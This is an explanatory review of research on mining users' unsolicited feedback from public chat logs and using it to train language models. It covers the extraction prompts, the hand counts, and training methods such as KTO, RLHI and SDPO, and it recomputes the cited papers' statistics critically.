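# Naturally Occurring Feedback in Human–Model Conversations: The Work of Leshem Choshen and Colleagues

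## Why look for training feedback in ordinary chats

Naturally occurring feedback is anything a user writes in a chat, without being asked for feedback, that shows how good the language model's last answer was. It may be thanks, a complaint that the answer was wrong, or the same question rephrased. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback*, argued that such feedback is common (about 30% of the chats they checked by hand contained some), that a program can extract it from chat logs, and that developers can use it to train better models.

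Shachar Don-Yehiya, the first author, and Omri Abend are at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Leshem Choshen earned a doctorate there, then moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. According to the Weizmann Institute's profile of Choshen, *Open-source language models* (2025), Choshen was to move to that institute in September 2026, but *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), a paper from that month, still lists Choshen's affiliations as IBM and MIT. Don-Yehiya's *Publications* page lists earlier papers by the three on machine translation and on how people reword their prompts to the image generator Midjourney.

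In March 2025, Choshen and colleagues revised their 2024 paper and renamed it *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*. The new title is bolder, but the abstract is more careful. They had first reported "significant performance improvements" from training, but now wrote that the feedback "shows promise".

### How human judgments turn a model into an assistant

A chat assistant starts as a pretrained model, which has learned only to continue text. If asked for the capital of Peru, it may answer or continue with four more quiz questions, since both are plausible continuations. Developers then train it to answer reliably, in the stage that OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* calls post-training.

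Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, further training in which the model learns to reproduce chosen example answers. This gives the model something to imitate and nothing to avoid. Preference training supplies the missing half: it makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. In the classic version an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and developers use many thousands of these choices to fit a reward model, a second model that scores answers as people would. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the standard assumption is that a person will prefer A with probability

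1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean that people would choose each answer half the time, and a two-point lead for A means that about 88% would choose A. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until these probabilities match the annotators' choices. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to write answers that score well. Latent Space's *RLHF 201* mentions a constraint that keeps the assistant from moving too far from its original behavior. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the annotators' judgments.

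Training on feedback requires human judgments, which developers usually get by paying people to rate, rank or write model answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call this paid annotation costly and "ultimately not scalable". Their introduction gives no prices, and the claim is too broad, because a company with enough money can buy more labels. It is much more plausible for a university group.

Their better argument is that feedback goes out of date. Models change quickly and people bring them tasks that nobody tried a year earlier, so judgments about an old model's answers become less useful as newer models replace it. They conclude that the data for aligning models (making them behave as people want) should keep changing too. Chat logs provide new data for as long as people keep chatting, without anyone having to pay for another dataset.

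In a talk at New York University, *Learning from Naturally Occurring Human Feedback*, Gao (2024) argued, much as the group does, that comparisons by paid annotators are expensive and rarely occur when people actually use a model. Someone who wants help with a cover letter gets one letter and reacts to it. Gao preferred to learn from the edits people make to text from AI writing assistants. These edits are a by-product of real work, but the preferences behind them have to be inferred.

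### The cheap substitute

Developers who can't afford annotators, or can't wait for them, often use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers. They can then use its choices in preference training instead of human ones.

Choshen and colleagues object that the judge has its own biases. In 2024 they cited evidence that language models favour longer answers regardless of quality. By 2026 Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a longer list, including position bias (the order of the two answers affects the verdict) and self-preference (a judge favours its own output). A model trained on such verdicts may learn to match the judge's biases, and this is hard to detect if the same kind of judge also grades the finished model.

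Choshen and colleagues argue that naturally occurring feedback is less open to these problems because each item rests on words that a person typed. They add that it is easier to explain and verify. If an answer is recorded as rejected, anyone can look up the sentence in which the user rejected it. The advantage is partial, because the group also relies on a language model to find the feedback in the logs, and that model can misread a new request as a complaint. But a human can check the log for this kind of misreading, which isn't possible with an unexplained preference for answer B.

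Choshen and colleagues pass rather quickly over the fact that users are not all careful graders. A user can thank a model for a false answer, and some users are hostile. Jason Weston, who worked on Meta's BlenderBot chatbots, gave a talk in 2023 on training models from ordinary users' chats. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, he described data that mixed good conversations and feedback with adversarial and toxic behaviour, so the training techniques had to learn from helpful people and ignore those trying to trick the model. An employer can train, check or dismiss paid annotators, but developers using chat logs have to filter the data afterwards.

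### What listeners do without being asked

When two people talk, the listener nods, frowns, or says "hmm" or "yeah", and the speaker adjusts. They seldom stop to ask for feedback, and they don't score each other's sentences. Don-Yehiya and colleagues base their proposal on this observation, which comes from research on face-to-face dialogue. They suggest that people do something similar with chat models, though text can't convey nods or facial expressions.

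The analogy makes it plausible that chats contain feedback, but it can't establish how much. Typing feedback takes more effort than nodding. One reason users might still do it is that correcting the model may get them a better answer on the next turn. Thanking the model brings no such benefit, so one would expect more complaints than praise. Before testing the idea, the authors narrowed it to explicit cues in the text, which they sorted into four kinds of negative feedback and one positive. They set aside silent signals such as moving on to a new question, which may well mean the user is satisfied but may also mean the user has given up.

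This separates their source from two older ones, requested ratings and requested comments. Ratings, the more familiar of the two, include thumbs-up buttons and votes between two answers. They are easy to process but give little information about what went wrong. Comments give more. In 2019 Braden Hancock and colleagues, including Weston, built a "self-feeding" chatbot that estimated how satisfied its user was and, when the estimate was low, asked for feedback to use as training data. The weakness of both sources is that they require asking the user, and Liu, Zhang and Choi note in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that direct requests for feedback can be disruptive. They also turned to chat logs, but were far less convinced that the feedback they found there was good for training.

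Researchers can collect unsolicited reactions without interrupting users. These reactions can be as detailed as requested comments, since a user may explain exactly what the answer should have contained. However, they are not labeled as feedback and are scattered among requests and small talk. Researchers also need access to the chats before they can search for feedback in them.

### Who has the chats

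The companies that run the models are mostly the ones that learn from users' chats. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, sharing is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and off by default for business and education plans and for developers who use the company's API. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in the data before training.

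Anthropic moved the same way in 2025. Before then, the company trained on consumers' chats with its assistant Claude only if they had opted in. Wheeler (2025) recorded the change to a policy that allows training unless the user opts out, in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, a note for the monitoring project Open Terms Archive. In *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025), Anthropic gave existing users until October 8, 2025 to choose, and extended data storage to five years for those who allow training.

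The large developers already have a stream of users' reactions, and many of those users consented only by never changing a setting. Researchers outside these companies lack this data. In the Weizmann Institute's profile, Choshen says that if one technology does everything, "the person who controls the technology has immense power", and that a company could sway opinions by slightly skewing its model's answers. He proposes shared ownership and creation of models. He also led a twenty-author paper, *The Future of Open Human Feedback*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, and his *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2024 talk on the same subject.

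The group's practical answer is a public pool of conversations. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) describe it in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin*, which they presented at a computational linguistics conference in Vienna in July 2025. The collection puts existing open datasets into one format, and anyone can add to it through a browser extension. It holds over 2.3 million conversations with more than 40 models, most of which other people collected. Over a million come from WildChat, a public set of conversations with ChatGPT. PRISM is far smaller but records the preferences of people born in 75 countries, which matters because the users behind most training data come from a small part of the world.

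Users opt in by installing the Chrome extension and accepting its terms. It then records every chat on the sites it supports, under a visible banner, unless the user presses a button to stop. Conversations stay on the user's computer for 24 hours, during which the user can reread them, rate them with a thumb up or down, and delete any of them. The remaining conversations then go to the group's server, where a script removes names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details. The researchers check each release by hand before publishing it.

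They warn that no text should be considered fully anonymous, since a person may be recognisable from what they wrote about. Users can ask for a published conversation to be removed, but by then somebody has very likely downloaded a copy. A company that trains on a chat keeps the text in-house, whereas anyone can read a chat in ShareLM. Giving users an extra day to reconsider is a reasonable response to that difference, but it doesn't fully solve the problem.

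There is little evidence on whether enough people will volunteer. Ten participants tried the extension and gave it an average of 4.8 out of 5 for installation and 4.7 for first use, and half of them used the pop-up window to rate or delete conversations. The trial tested whether the software is pleasant to use, but not whether anyone would keep it running for a year. The participants rated their everyday use of open models at only 2.7 out of 5, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that the number of users is still not large. A better sign of demand is ShareGPT, an earlier extension that gathered over 400,000 ChatGPT conversations even though users had to click to share each one. Its programming interface later shut down, with some 90,000 conversations published. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also point out that whoever serves a model could collect chats more easily than an extension can,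 because users wouldn't have to install anything.

Chatbot Arena, a website run by the research group LMSYS, already works roughly like that. It gives visitors access to many models in exchange for their conversations. For the 2024 paper, the authors used existing conversations instead of waiting for volunteers. They took them from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the same group's public collection of about a million real conversations with 25 models.

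## Finding the feedback in chat logs

### What counts as feedback

In their 2024 paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues sorted naturally occurring feedback into five categories, the first four negative and the last positive.

| Category | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | Repeats or rewords the request | "Actually, I wanted..." |
| Correction | Points out an error and explains what is wrong or how to fix it | "No, I wanted..." |
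| Complaint without correction | Says only that the answer is wrong | "That's incorrect" |
| Request for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have contained | "Can you provide a code solution for this?" |
| Praise | Thanks the model or confirms that the answer was good | "Thank you!" |

The negative categories come from *Learning From Free-Text Human Feedback* (2023). Petrak, Moosavi and colleagues read 1,200 dialogues from six older datasets and noted how people react to a conversation partner's mistakes. Choshen and colleagues added a category for praise and dropped the one for ignoring a mistake and carrying on, because nobody can recognize an ignored mistake unless someone has already marked it.

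They also broadened the category of requests for clarification. In the older list, it mostly covered doubt about an answer, as in "Are you sure?" In the new list, it also includes requests for missing detail, which are hard to tell apart from ordinary follow-up questions. If someone gets a soup recipe and then asks how long the soup keeps, the recipe may have been incomplete, or the user may have thought of something else.

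The group calls all these cues explicit because they are visible in the text. Other researchers use the word differently. Liu and colleagues call the same cues implicit to distinguish them from requested feedback, while *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) classes praise and criticism as explicit in its labeling instructions. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), Chang, Gomez and colleagues used mouse movements and eye gaze to predict which answers people preferred, with 64% accuracy compared with 55% from the text alone.

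### Counting by hand

The group used chats from LMSYS's website, where about 210,000 visitors between April and August 2023 could talk to a single model or to two side by side (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, 2023). Almost half of the chats are with Vicuna-13B because it was the site's default model. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the chats as evaluation sessions in which users "probe and compare models". That probably doesn't describe everyone who used the default model, but people on such a site may well be more critical than someone who needs help with a letter.

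One author read the first 300 chats with at least two turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's answer. A one-turn chat can't contain feedback because the user writes nothing after the answer. After removing offensive and non-English chats, the author had 223 left. Of these, 77 contained a total of 101 cases of feedback: 37 rephrasings, 24 requests for clarification, 18 corrections, 13 complaints without correction and 9 instances of praise.

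The paper reports that about 30% of chats contain feedback, but the 77 chats with feedback are either 26% of all 300 chats or 35% of the 223 that weren't discarded. The higher figure makes more sense because the annotator didn't look for feedback in the discarded chats. Both figures cover only multi-turn chats, which make up about a third of LMSYS-Chat-1M. Including one-turn chats lowers the 35% to about 12%.

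A second annotator labeled the first 100 chats again, of which 68 passed the filter. The group measured agreement on whether something was feedback with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the annotators agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.65. If both annotators had marked 35% of the chats, for example, they would agree on 54.5% by chance, and a kappa of 0.65 would mean that they actually agreed on about 84%. When both saw feedback, they chose the same category 79% of the time. This is decent agreement for such a vague concept, but it means we can't expect a program to match one person's labels perfectly.

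### Is feedback becoming more common?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that people give more feedback as models improve because they expect more of the models and talk to them more naturally. Their evidence is a comparison of LMSYS-Chat-1M with one older dataset, conversations with the 2019 "self-feeding" chatbot. Petrak and colleagues found 11 cases of feedback in 100 of those conversations, less than half the rate in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

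This comparison doesn't hold up, because those 100 chats weren't a random sample of the dataset. Petrak and colleagues first used a program to select chats containing sentences similar to known complaints. It selected 26.6% of the chatbot's conversations. They then annotated 100 of the selected chats and 100 of the rejected ones, which they called "random". The 11 cases come from the rejected chats, while the selected chats had 88 cases per 100.

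Weighting the two groups by their size gives an estimate for the whole dataset:

0.266 × 88 + 0.734 × 11 ≈ 31 cases per 100 chats

The comparable figure for LMSYS-Chat-1M is 41 cases per 100 chats (92 in 223), excluding praise because Petrak and colleagues didn't count it. Dividing by all 300 chats instead gives 31 per 100, and the difference disappears.

Even a clear difference between the two datasets would be hard to interpret, because they differ in much more than age. The 2019 chatbot often ignored questions or changed the subject without reason, so its users had plenty to complain about. This evidence gives little reason to think feedback is increasing, though it may be. The case for using chat logs doesn't depend on an increase, since 31 cases of feedback per 100 chats would already be a lot.

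### Extracting the feedback with a language model

The group could read a few hundred chats by hand but not hundreds of thousands, so they used Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from Mistral, to find the feedback. In their trials, it did better than GPT-3.5 and Yi-34B-Chat, another open model.

The prompt contains a short definition and an example of each of the five categories, along with an instruction to find such responses in a conversation. Mixtral has to return each one in JSON, a text format with labeled fields that programs can easily read. One field is for the category and the other is for the user's words. If there is no feedback, Mixtral returns "No Feedback" and an empty text field. The group also tried adding worked examples to the prompt, but these seemed to confuse the model, probably because the conversations were long and it had trouble keeping them apart.

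A script then discards any item that lacks one of the two fields, has a category that isn't on the list, or quotes words that don't appear in any of the user's messages. The last check removes complaints that nobody wrote, though Mixtral can still misinterpret what a user meant.

To test the method, the group compared its output with the hand-labeled chats. They counted an extracted passage as correct if it lay within a passage that the annotator had marked and was at least half as long. Mixtral found 134 passages, of which 58 were correct. This gives

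precision = 58 / 134 = 0.43

recall = 58 / 101 ≈ 0.57

The paper reports a recall of 0.58, estimated by repeatedly resampling the data. More than half of what Mixtral extracted was wrong, and it missed more than 40% of the real feedback. If the category must also be right, only 38 passages count as correct, and precision drops to 0.28 and recall to 0.38.

These figures may slightly understate Mixtral's performance. If the annotator marked half a sentence and Mixtral quoted all of it, the rule counts that as an error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also consider many of the false positives debatable. In their example, a user says they would like to know how the model works, gets a general explanation, and asks "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labeled this a request for clarification, while the annotator saw a new request. The annotator's reading seems right, since the user hadn't asked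 for building instructions before.

Some of these errors may come from mismatched instructions about requests for clarification, the second most common category. The annotators' guidelines described such a request as asking for something that was missing from the answer, while Mixtral's prompt contained only the description "the user asks for clarification" and the older example, "Are you sure?" The length limit may also have lowered recall. Mixtral could write at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) per chat, and the average extracted passage is about 52 tokens long, so it had room for perhaps three or four items.

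Mixtral was much better at telling positive feedback from negative. Among the passages it found correctly, it never confused praise with any of the negative categories. This matters because training on a complaint mistaken for praise would teach a model to repeat a bad answer.

The group also tried three changes to the prompt, and none of them helped:

- Without categories, the prompt told Mixtral to find any text that indicated how satisfied the user was and to rate the satisfaction from 1 to 5. Mixtral returned 693 passages, and not one matched the hand labels. Many were the user's opening request, written before the model had answered anything.
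- With only two categories, rephrasing and praise, precision for praise was 0.5. For rephrasing it was 0.43, and just 0.17 when the category had to be right, partly because Mixtral made up new categories such as "Asking for Assistance".
- When the prompt asked for a confidence score from 1 to 5, Mixtral gave over 96% of the items a 5. Most of the rest were items that the script would have removed anyway.

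The first result is the most useful. Mixtral needed to sort messages into the five categories to identify feedback, even though asking whether the user is satisfied seems simpler.

### From 300 chats to a dataset

The group then ran the method on all 334,319 multi-turn chats in LMSYS-Chat-1M. It extracted 173,859 feedback items from 115,312 chats, and the group released these items as a public dataset. Negative items outnumber positive ones by about 15 to 1. The group describes this as similar to the hand count, where the ratio was closer to 10 to 1.

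The paper gives no figure for how much of the dataset is real feedback. At a precision of 0.43, roughly 75,000 of the 173,859 items would be real feedback, and about 49,000 of those would also have the right category. This estimate assumes that Mixtral did as well on the full collection as on the test chats, which were all inoffensive and in English. About a fifth of the full collection is in other languages.

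Mixtral took about ten seconds per chat on one graphics card, so processing all 334,319 conversations would take around 930 GPU-hours, or about five days on eight cards. A university group can manage that, and it is far less work than having people read the conversations.

To see whether the method works elsewhere, the group tried it on WildChat, a dataset of 1,039,785 chats. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected them between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their conversations. About 41% of the chats have more than one turn, and users' messages are on average four times as long as in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A later release runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only the chats from before September 2024, because the later ones contain huge spikes of activity that doesn't look like conversation.

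Mixtral found feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 multi-turn chats in WildChat and in 454 of the first 1,000 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that feedback is about equally common in both. But the full run found feedback in only 34% of chats, and the difference from the 45% in the LMSYS-Chat-1M sample is far too large to be chance. The chats at the start of the collection may contain unusually frequent feedback, a problem that a random sample would have avoided. If they do, the hand count, which used the first 300, is also too high.

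### What other researchers found

Liu and colleagues, at New York University, labeled every user message after the first in 109 chats. Seventy-five of these were the LMSYS chats in which Choshen and colleagues had already found feedback, so they can't show how common feedback is. The other 34 were a random sample from WildChat. By Liu and colleagues' count, 30 of the 34 second messages in that sample contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth turn onward.

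They also wrote a new prompt, with four worked examples and an instruction to label every user message, and compared it with the original, using GPT-4o-mini for both. In the easier test, the model received only a request, the answer and the user's reaction, which always contained feedback. In the harder test, it received the full conversation.

| | Short excerpts, original prompt | Short excerpts, new prompt | Full chats, original prompt | Full chats, new prompt |
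|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 84.2% | 100% | 76.0% | 61.1% |
| Recall | 44.9% | 69.2% | 27.0% | 35.9% |
| Accuracy with exact category | 43.2% | 47.4% | 22.3% | 49.0% |

The new prompt is clearly better on short excerpts. On full conversations, it finds more feedback and categorizes it more accurately, but it also raises more false alarms. The choice of prompt depends on whether a developer prefers more data or cleaner data.

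The original prompt's precision of 76% isn't comparable to Mixtral's 43%. Liu and colleagues' error counts imply that at least two thirds of the messages in the full-chat test contained feedback, so there were fewer chances for false alarms. A program that labeled every message as feedback would have had higher precision and recall than both prompts. The test shows that long chats are hard for the model, but not how well either prompt would do on ordinary logs.

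A much larger count comes from Meta. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat's multi-turn chats before training on them. Of these messages, 27.07% were opening requests, 40.40% were new requests, 26.51% were retries with feedback, 4.77% were retries without feedback and 1.25% were praise. Opening requests can't be feedback. About 45% of the remaining messages are praise or one of the two kinds of retry, which all count as feedback in Choshen and colleagues' sense. In Liu and colleagues' small sample from the same collection, the figure is 92%.

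The sample alone can't explain such a wide gap. The teams probably also distinguish feedback from new requests differently, and Meta's definition of feedback is rather broad. In one of its examples of a retry with feedback, a user asks what wearing a hood means in a fictional world and then asks how different social classes there see it, but the second question could just as well be a new request.

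Meta's method makes such cases hard to avoid. The prompt included the user's first request and the current message, but not the model's answers. If someone asks for a poem and later asks for more rhymes, GPT-4o can detect that the task is the same, but not whether the poem was any good. In a long chat about one task, nearly every message looks like another attempt at the first request, which may be why Jin and colleagues classify 83% of messages after the fifth turn as retries with feedback.

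Even real feedback may apply to only one person. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated their extraction in 2026 with a newer model, they also filtered out personal wishes, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan, and kept 47.9% of the feedback.

Praise is rare in all the counts. It made up 9 of the 101 cases in the hand count and about one in 16 items in the released dataset, and Meta found 25 retries for every message of praise. Jin and colleagues attribute this to satisfied users often just ending the conversation.

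## Training a model on the feedback

Suppose a user asks for a summary, gets a full page, and writes "No, I wanted two sentences." A developer can record the long answer as bad and ignore the rest of the message, have a model rewrite the summary in two sentences and train on the rewrite, or measure which words of the long answer the model would have avoided if it had known about the complaint beforehand. Each option uses more of the message than the one before, and researchers tried them in roughly that order.

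### Imitating the answers that users praised

Don-Yehiya and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning on answers that Mixtral had labelled as praised by users. They trained on 8,448 of these answers and set aside a separate fifth of the total to choose the best version of each model. They used three pretrained models: Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 2.8B and Mistral 7B (sizes in billions of parameters).

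Each trained model and its pretrained original then wrote the next answer in conversations from OpenAssistant, a dataset of chats written entirely by people. One in-house annotator compared 100 pairs of answers per model without knowing which model wrote which answer. GPT-4 and two open reward models also compared the answers. The table shows how often each judge preferred the trained model, and it includes two later experiments with Mistral 7B.

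| Training data | Model | Human | GPT-4 | Eurus-RM-7b | FsfairX-LLaMA3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praised answers | Pythia 1.4B | 69% | 65% | 31% | 48% |
| Praised answers | Pythia 2.8B | 81.5% | 74% | 38% | 60% |
| Praised answers | Mistral 7B | 77% | 78% | 70% | 72% |
| Random chats | Mistral 7B | not tested | 75% | 64% | 68% |
| Praised answers, then praise and complaints | Mistral 7B | not tested | 79% | 74% | 75% |

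The annotator and GPT-4 preferred the trained model at every size, but Eurus clearly preferred both untrained Pythia models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that the reward models had been trained only on stronger models' answers and so couldn't judge weak ones. That is plausible, since all four judges roughly agree about Mistral 7B, but the explanation came after the results and nobody tested it. The group also concludes that larger models gain more. GPT-4's verdicts fit this, but the annotator's highest win rate is for the middle-sized model.

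The paper gives a single significance level for all these results, p < 10e−9, which is 10⁻⁸. This can't be right for the human test. If the annotator had no real preference, the number of wins in 100 comparisons would behave like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The chance of at least 69 wins would be

P(69 or more) = [C(100, 69) + C(100, 70) + ... + C(100, 100)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0001,

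where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k comparisons out of 100. Even 77 wins gives about 3 × 10⁻⁸, so only the result for Pythia 2.8B passes the stated threshold. A p-value of 0.0001 is still strong evidence that this annotator preferred the trained model. But it is one person's preference, and with 100 pairs the true win rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 78%.

### How much of the gain comes from praise

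A pretrained model is easy to beat because training on almost any collection of chats should make it a better assistant. Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked this by training Mistral 7B on an equal number of examples chosen at random from LMSYS-Chat-1M, whether or not users had liked the answers.

Training on random chats worked nearly as well. Eurus, FsfairX and GPT-4 gave the resulting model win rates of 64%, 68% and 75%, compared with 70%, 72% and 78% for the model trained on praised answers. Random chats produced 70%, 82% and 89% of the gain from praised answers, measured from 50%, where neither model is better. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning how to answer in a chat and from imitating the fairly capable models in the logs.

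The remaining gap of three to six points is in the same direction for all three judges, so praise may well have helped. But the evidence is thin. The group tried random chats with only one model, used no human judge, and never compared the two trained models directly. They also don't report how many answers GPT-4 compared. A difference between 75% and 78% would need roughly 1,500 comparisons per model to be significant at the usual 5% level, or somewhat fewer if both models answered the same prompts.

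Selecting praised answers may also just select answers from the better of the 25 models in the logs. If so, a developer could get the same benefit by choosing chats with those models, without looking for feedback.

### Adding the complaints

Fine-tuning on praise discards most of the dataset, because complaints are much more common. Preference training can use complaints, but direct preference optimization (DPO), the standard method for training directly on preferences, needs a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. Chat logs rarely contain such pairs, since the praised answer might be about cooking and the rejected one about tax.

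Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a method that needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each answer. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. It starts by measuring how much training has changed the probability of an answer:

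r = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here x is the conversation so far and y is the answer. π is the answer's probability under the model in training, and π_ref is its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. At first r is zero, and it rises as the answer becomes more likely. The reference point, z₀, is the average of r over the answers the model would now write. Each labeled answer then gets a value v:

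- for a good answer, v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀))
- for a bad answer, v = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r))

The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t) is the same S-shaped curve that turns reward scores into probabilities. β controls how quickly the curve levels off, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights of good and bad answers. Training minimizes the average of λ − v, where λ is the weight for each answer's label. KTO makes good answers more likely and bad answers less likely, relative to how far the model has moved overall.

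For example, suppose β is 0.1, both weights are 1, and z₀ is zero. If r is 10, the answer has become about 22,000 times as likely, which is a modest change per token over several hundred tokens. If the answer is good, v is 0.73 and the loss is 0.27. If it is bad, v is 0.27 and the loss is 0.73, so training pushes its probability back down.

The S-shape is useful for noisy data because the curve is almost flat at both ends, so an answer with an extreme r has little effect on training. If an answer labeled "good" has become very unlikely, the label may be wrong, and KTO largely ignores the answer. But Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that KTO can also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

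The weights can compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad answers. If there are ten bad answers for every good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving each good answer 10 to 15 times the weight of a bad one. In one experiment they discarded 90% of the good answers, and a Llama 7B model trained with KTO still did at least as well as one trained with DPO on the full data.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues instead dealt with the imbalance by discarding much of the negative feedback. They used only a sample of the corrections and the complaints without correction, which they considered the clearest negative signals. They then used KTO to train the Mistral model they had already trained on praise, which raised its win rates over the pretrained model to 74% (Eurus), 75% (FsfairX) and 79% (GPT-4).

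That is one to four points more than praise alone. The complaints may explain the gain, but the model also received additional training, and the group didn't run a comparison with shuffled labels to separate the two effects. The test may also understate how much complaints can help, because the group used a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the starting value that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO.

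### Rewriting the answer

Labeling a page-long summary "bad" teaches a model to avoid it, but not to write two sentences instead. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to find dissatisfied reactions in WildChat, summarize what each user wanted, and write a new answer with that summary as an instruction. They paired the new answers with the ones users had complained about, which gave 20,281 preference pairs.

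Training on these pairs raised the score of Microsoft's small model Phi 3 from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2. In this test, an LLM judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's, and the score is corrected for length. Phi 3 reached 32.5% when trained on a similar number of pairs that GPT-4 had written and judged without user feedback. Another model, Qwen 2, did slightly better with the pairs made without user feedback, scoring 40.6% compared with 39.4%. The quality of GPT-4's writing probably explains most of the improvement.

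Jin and colleagues had the model rewrite its own answers, so that it couldn't simply copy a stronger one. They published their method, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), in September 2025. Its main version works as follows:

1. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writes new answers to the users' messages in WildChat, replacing ChatGPT's.
2. A language model reads each user's past messages and writes a profile of up to five points about the answers that user prefers.
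3. When a user tries again with feedback, Llama revises its previous answer accordingly. The revision becomes the preferred answer and the original the rejected one.
4. A reward model scores both answers, taking the profile into account. The filter discards the pair if the revision scores lower than the original, and also removes pairs that suggest a poor or ambiguous prompt.

DPO then trains Llama on the remaining pairs, increasing the gap between r for the preferred answer and r for the rejected one. The prompt includes the user's profile, so the model can learn how profiles relate to good answers.

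In the first step, Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's to avoid training on ChatGPT's output, but the users were reacting to the original answers, so their feedback may not fit the new ones. For example, a complaint that an essay is too short may now follow a Llama essay that was long enough.

To test whether the feedback mattered, the researchers trained another model on rewrites that Llama produced without access to the user's reaction or the earlier answer. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2 and on chats from 100 WildChat users. In the WildChat test, OpenAI's o3 model received a profile of each user and judged whether that user would prefer the new answer or ChatGPT's original.

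| Model | User-specific test | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Trained on rewrites made without feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Trained on rewrites made with feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% |

On the user-specific test, rewriting without feedback produced 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained. Feedback added the other 5.7 points, but only half a point on AlpacaEval. Feedback seems to help a model suit the users in the logs more than it helps the model answer questions in general.

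The filter made a much larger difference. Jin and colleagues report a gain of 2.5 points on the user-specific test without it and 23.4 with it. Going by their table, the gain with the filter is 19.5, or 23.6 if the model also sees the profile during the test. Most of the benefit therefore depends on a reward model that picks out the good rewrites, and reward models learn from labeled preferences.

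The reward model's role is even clearer in another version of RLHI, which uses no reactions to individual answers. Llama writes 64 answers to a request, and the reward model selects the best and worst for training. This version scored 77.9% on AlpacaEval with user profiles and 77.0% without them, more than twice the score of the feedback-guided rewrites.

Jin and colleagues also tested feedback on mathematics, using 10,000 incorrect solutions and simulated users who said only where the first mistake was. Training on the corrected solutions raised Llama's average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. Pointing out an error can therefore be useful even if the user doesn't give the right answer, but the error locations here came from human annotators who had checked every step and are more reliable than ordinary users.

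*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents UNO, a system for handling unreliable feedback. UNO turns users' reactions into short rules and checks whether the model would have produced similar rules itself. If so, UNO trains an adapter (a small set of additional weights) to write better answers. If not, the feedback could be valuable or just noise, so UNO trains an adapter that only criticizes drafts.

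Training on the same data without this sorting was unstable. On one group of tasks, DPO lowered the score of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model from 74.4 to 70.4, while UNO raised it to 77.1. The users in this test were simulated, but UNO also did best in a smaller test on real chats.

### Learning in hindsight

Rewriting requires a new answer and some way to check that it is better. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, March 2026) presents a method that needs neither, called self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). SDPO uses the same model to re-evaluate its original answer, this time with the user's next message added to the input.

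The model calculates the probability of each token in the answer twice, once as usual and once with the user's next message added to the prompt. The training signal for token number i is the logarithm of the ratio:

A_i = log [π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i)]

As before, x is the conversation and y is the answer. The user's next message is o, and y_<i is the part of the answer before token i. Training makes token i more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if A_i is negative.

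In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "YES" or "NO". The model replies "YES, water is wet." and the user complains: "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.20 originally and 0.02 once the model has seen the complaint. Then

A = log(0.02 / 0.20) = log(0.1) ≈ −2.3,

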